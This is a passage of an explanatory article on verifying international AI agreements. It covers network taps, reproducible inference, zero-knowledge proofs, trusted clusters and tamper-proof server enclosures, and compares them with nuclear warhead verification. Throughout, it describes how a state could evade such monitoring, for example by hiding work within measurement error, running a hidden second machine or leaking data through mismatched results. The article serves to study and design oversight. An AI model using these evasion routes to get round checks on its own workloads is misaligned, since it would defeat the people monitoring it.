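1. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, hashes everything that enters or leaves a pod. It sends only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The prover keeps the original data, with notes on what each stretch of traffic contains.
3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random. The prover feeds the matching data into a set of isolated computers inside the data centre.
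4. These computers repeat the calculation, check that it gives the recorded output, and check that the treaty allowed it.
5. Only a short result in an agreed format leaves the data centre.

The prover can see everything the tap sends, because a simple glass splitter copies the signal to both sides. The prover also has the original traffic, so it can recompute the hashes and check that the tap has added nothing.

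Step 4 is difficult because computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order gives a slightly different result. The prover must therefore record details such as how many requests a chip handled at once. Cankaya has shown that another computer can then exactly reproduce the result of a model with 4 billion weights.

As a further check, Baker and colleagues suggest measuring how much power the chips use. Chips that use more than the declared work needs may also be doing something else. The estimate would be imprecise, so a prover could hide a small amount of extra work within the margin of error.

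### Proofs about weights

Because weights are digital, the prover could also use an ordinary zero-knowledge proof of a statement such as "I know weights with this hash, and a model with these weights gives this answer to this request." The verifier would never see the weights, and neither side would need isolated computers. An article in Lawfare argues that such privacy-preserving methods could let the US and China verify a treaty without revealing their secrets.

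These proofs exist, but they take a lot of computation. Cankaya cites a system called ZKML, which took about an hour on 128 processor cores to produce a proof for a model with 81 million weights. A later system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words).

Random sampling reduces the number of proofs needed. Cankaya imagines 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day with a model of this size. Another 100 chips, used only for proofs, could check about 10,800 random requests a day. If all of them pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules, though that could still be nearly 5 million requests. For a model 100 times as large, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as long.

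All these figures are for inference. In 2023, Shavit considered cryptographic proofs too inefficient for large training runs, so that design repeats parts of the run instead. The proofs also use whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so a proof may describe a very close approximation of the chip's calculation rather than the exact one.

Even an exact proof that took little computation would show only that certain numbers are consistent with each other. The prover could produce a valid proof about a permitted model on one machine while a second machine trained a prohibited one. The proof would not reveal the second machine, or show that the request and answer had ever passed through the data centre. In Cankaya's design, the tap links the proof to real traffic by committing the prover to that traffic when it occurs. Someone still has to check that the tap is on the right cable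 and that there is no other cable.

Perry and Zhukov accept a similar limit in their system, which tracks declared warheads using digital commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. They expect it to complement other verification methods, not replace them.

### Where the comparison with warheads breaks down

A warhead comparison measures two objects that should stay the same, so if an inspector doubts the result, the two sides can repeat the measurement the next day. A claim about a workload is about a past calculation, and if nobody recorded that calculation, no later measurement of the chip can recover it. Equipment that monitors AI chips therefore has to work continuously, while a neutron detector has to work only during the inspection.

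Weights are also easier to hide than warheads. Shavit points out that once a prohibited model exists, its owner can copy the weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. Finding the chips that trained the model would not remove the copies.

In other ways, AI is easier to verify. One measurement on a warhead can take hours, but a computer can check thousands of requests a day. Digital commitments also avoid the problem that noise in radiographs causes for preloads, since two copies of a file are identical.

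A series of "pass" results can leak information even if each one reveals nothing by itself. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that their timing could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. An adversary could combine this with satellite images, power consumption data and job advertisements. A simulator that did not know the laboratory's schedule could not reproduce the timing, so the series would not be zero-knowledge unless the prover sent results at fixed intervals.

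Deciding what to measure is also harder for AI. The definition of a genuine warhead stays fixed, but better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computation. A run that stays below the limit might therefore create the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent. Proving which model ran would also not show that the model was safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nuclear inspectors can test their measurements against objective standards, while AI researchers have no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in advance.

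### Trusted enclosures and shared computers

If zero-knowledge proofs require too much computation, a computer needs access to the secret data to repeat the workload. Baker and colleagues propose a trusted cluster for this. The verifier supplies and operates the computers, while the prover controls the building around them and limits what leaves it. The verifier can then run almost any test, and the prover knows that only a small amount of information gets out.

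Such a cluster is an information barrier. As *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) points out about warheads, a barrier shifts the problem from checking the object to checking the barrier. The cluster still has an advantage over security features inside AI chips, because its designers can put security before speed and it can be added to existing data centres.

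A more ambitious proposal is to put each AI server in a tamper-proof enclosure that blocks prohibited workloads. Some versions of a design called Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees do this. The main advantage is that the enclosure would also work in a secret data centre, which inspections and taps cannot reach.

But a prover with a secret data centre could spend years trying to break the enclosure without anyone watching. Cankaya thinks complete protection against such an adversary is unlikely in the near future, if it is possible at all. The lock would also give whoever controls it power over another country's computers. Its designers suggest reducing this risk by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

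Cankaya is equally doubtful that two rival states could agree to trust one complex computer, since nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build trusted electronics and succeeded only with very simple circuits. In Cankaya's design, the prover, the verifier and a third party each provide a computer. All three computers receive the same data, and a result is released only if their outputs match. The verifier's computer cannot send out a secret because the prover's computer would have to send the same message. If the prover's computer changed a fail to a pass, its output would no longer match the verifier's.

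As with disposable circuits, the verifier's computer could still leak information one bit at a time by giving results that differ from the others', so the two sides would have to limit the number of mismatches. The three computers must also be different enough that one attack could not compromise them all, yet still give identical results.

In the LessWrong discussion of Cankaya's draft, one reader expected the AI programs that look for prohibited uses to raise many false alarms. A cheating prover could then persuade the verifier to ignore a real alarm. Cankaya agrees that the two sides would need a procedure for telling faults from cheating, but leaves it for later work.

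### What people have built

| Method | Status |
|---|---|
| On-site inspection of chips | In use for US export controls |
| Reports of a chip's identity and location | In use by Nvidia |
| Secure processing inside AI chips | On sale, but probably not secure against a state |
| Network taps | In ordinary commercial use, not yet built for mutual distrust |
| Exact repetition of inference | Shown for a model with 4 billion weights |
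| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Shown for a model with 13 billion weights |
| Three computers that must agree | Design |
| Tamper-proof servers that refuse prohibited work | Design |

The UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests in a pilot of secure processing with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot showed that such tests can work between partners who cooperate, but it did not test whether the hardware would withstand an attack by one of them.

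Researchers disagree somewhat about how soon a complete system could be ready. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford, concludes that verifying AI work in data centres appears possible within a few years, given serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to evade the technical methods until research advances substantially. In the meantime, they suggest interviews, whistleblower protection and intelligence work, which need little new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that more access for inspectors can often make up for missing technology. That would make a treaty possible sooner, but states would have to reveal more of what they want to protect.

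The two sides would also have to agree on how much cheating to tolerate. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which would have required inspections. For AI, the sampling formula gives the number of chips to inspect for a 95% chance of finding a 1% violation, but governments would have to decide whether that was good enough.
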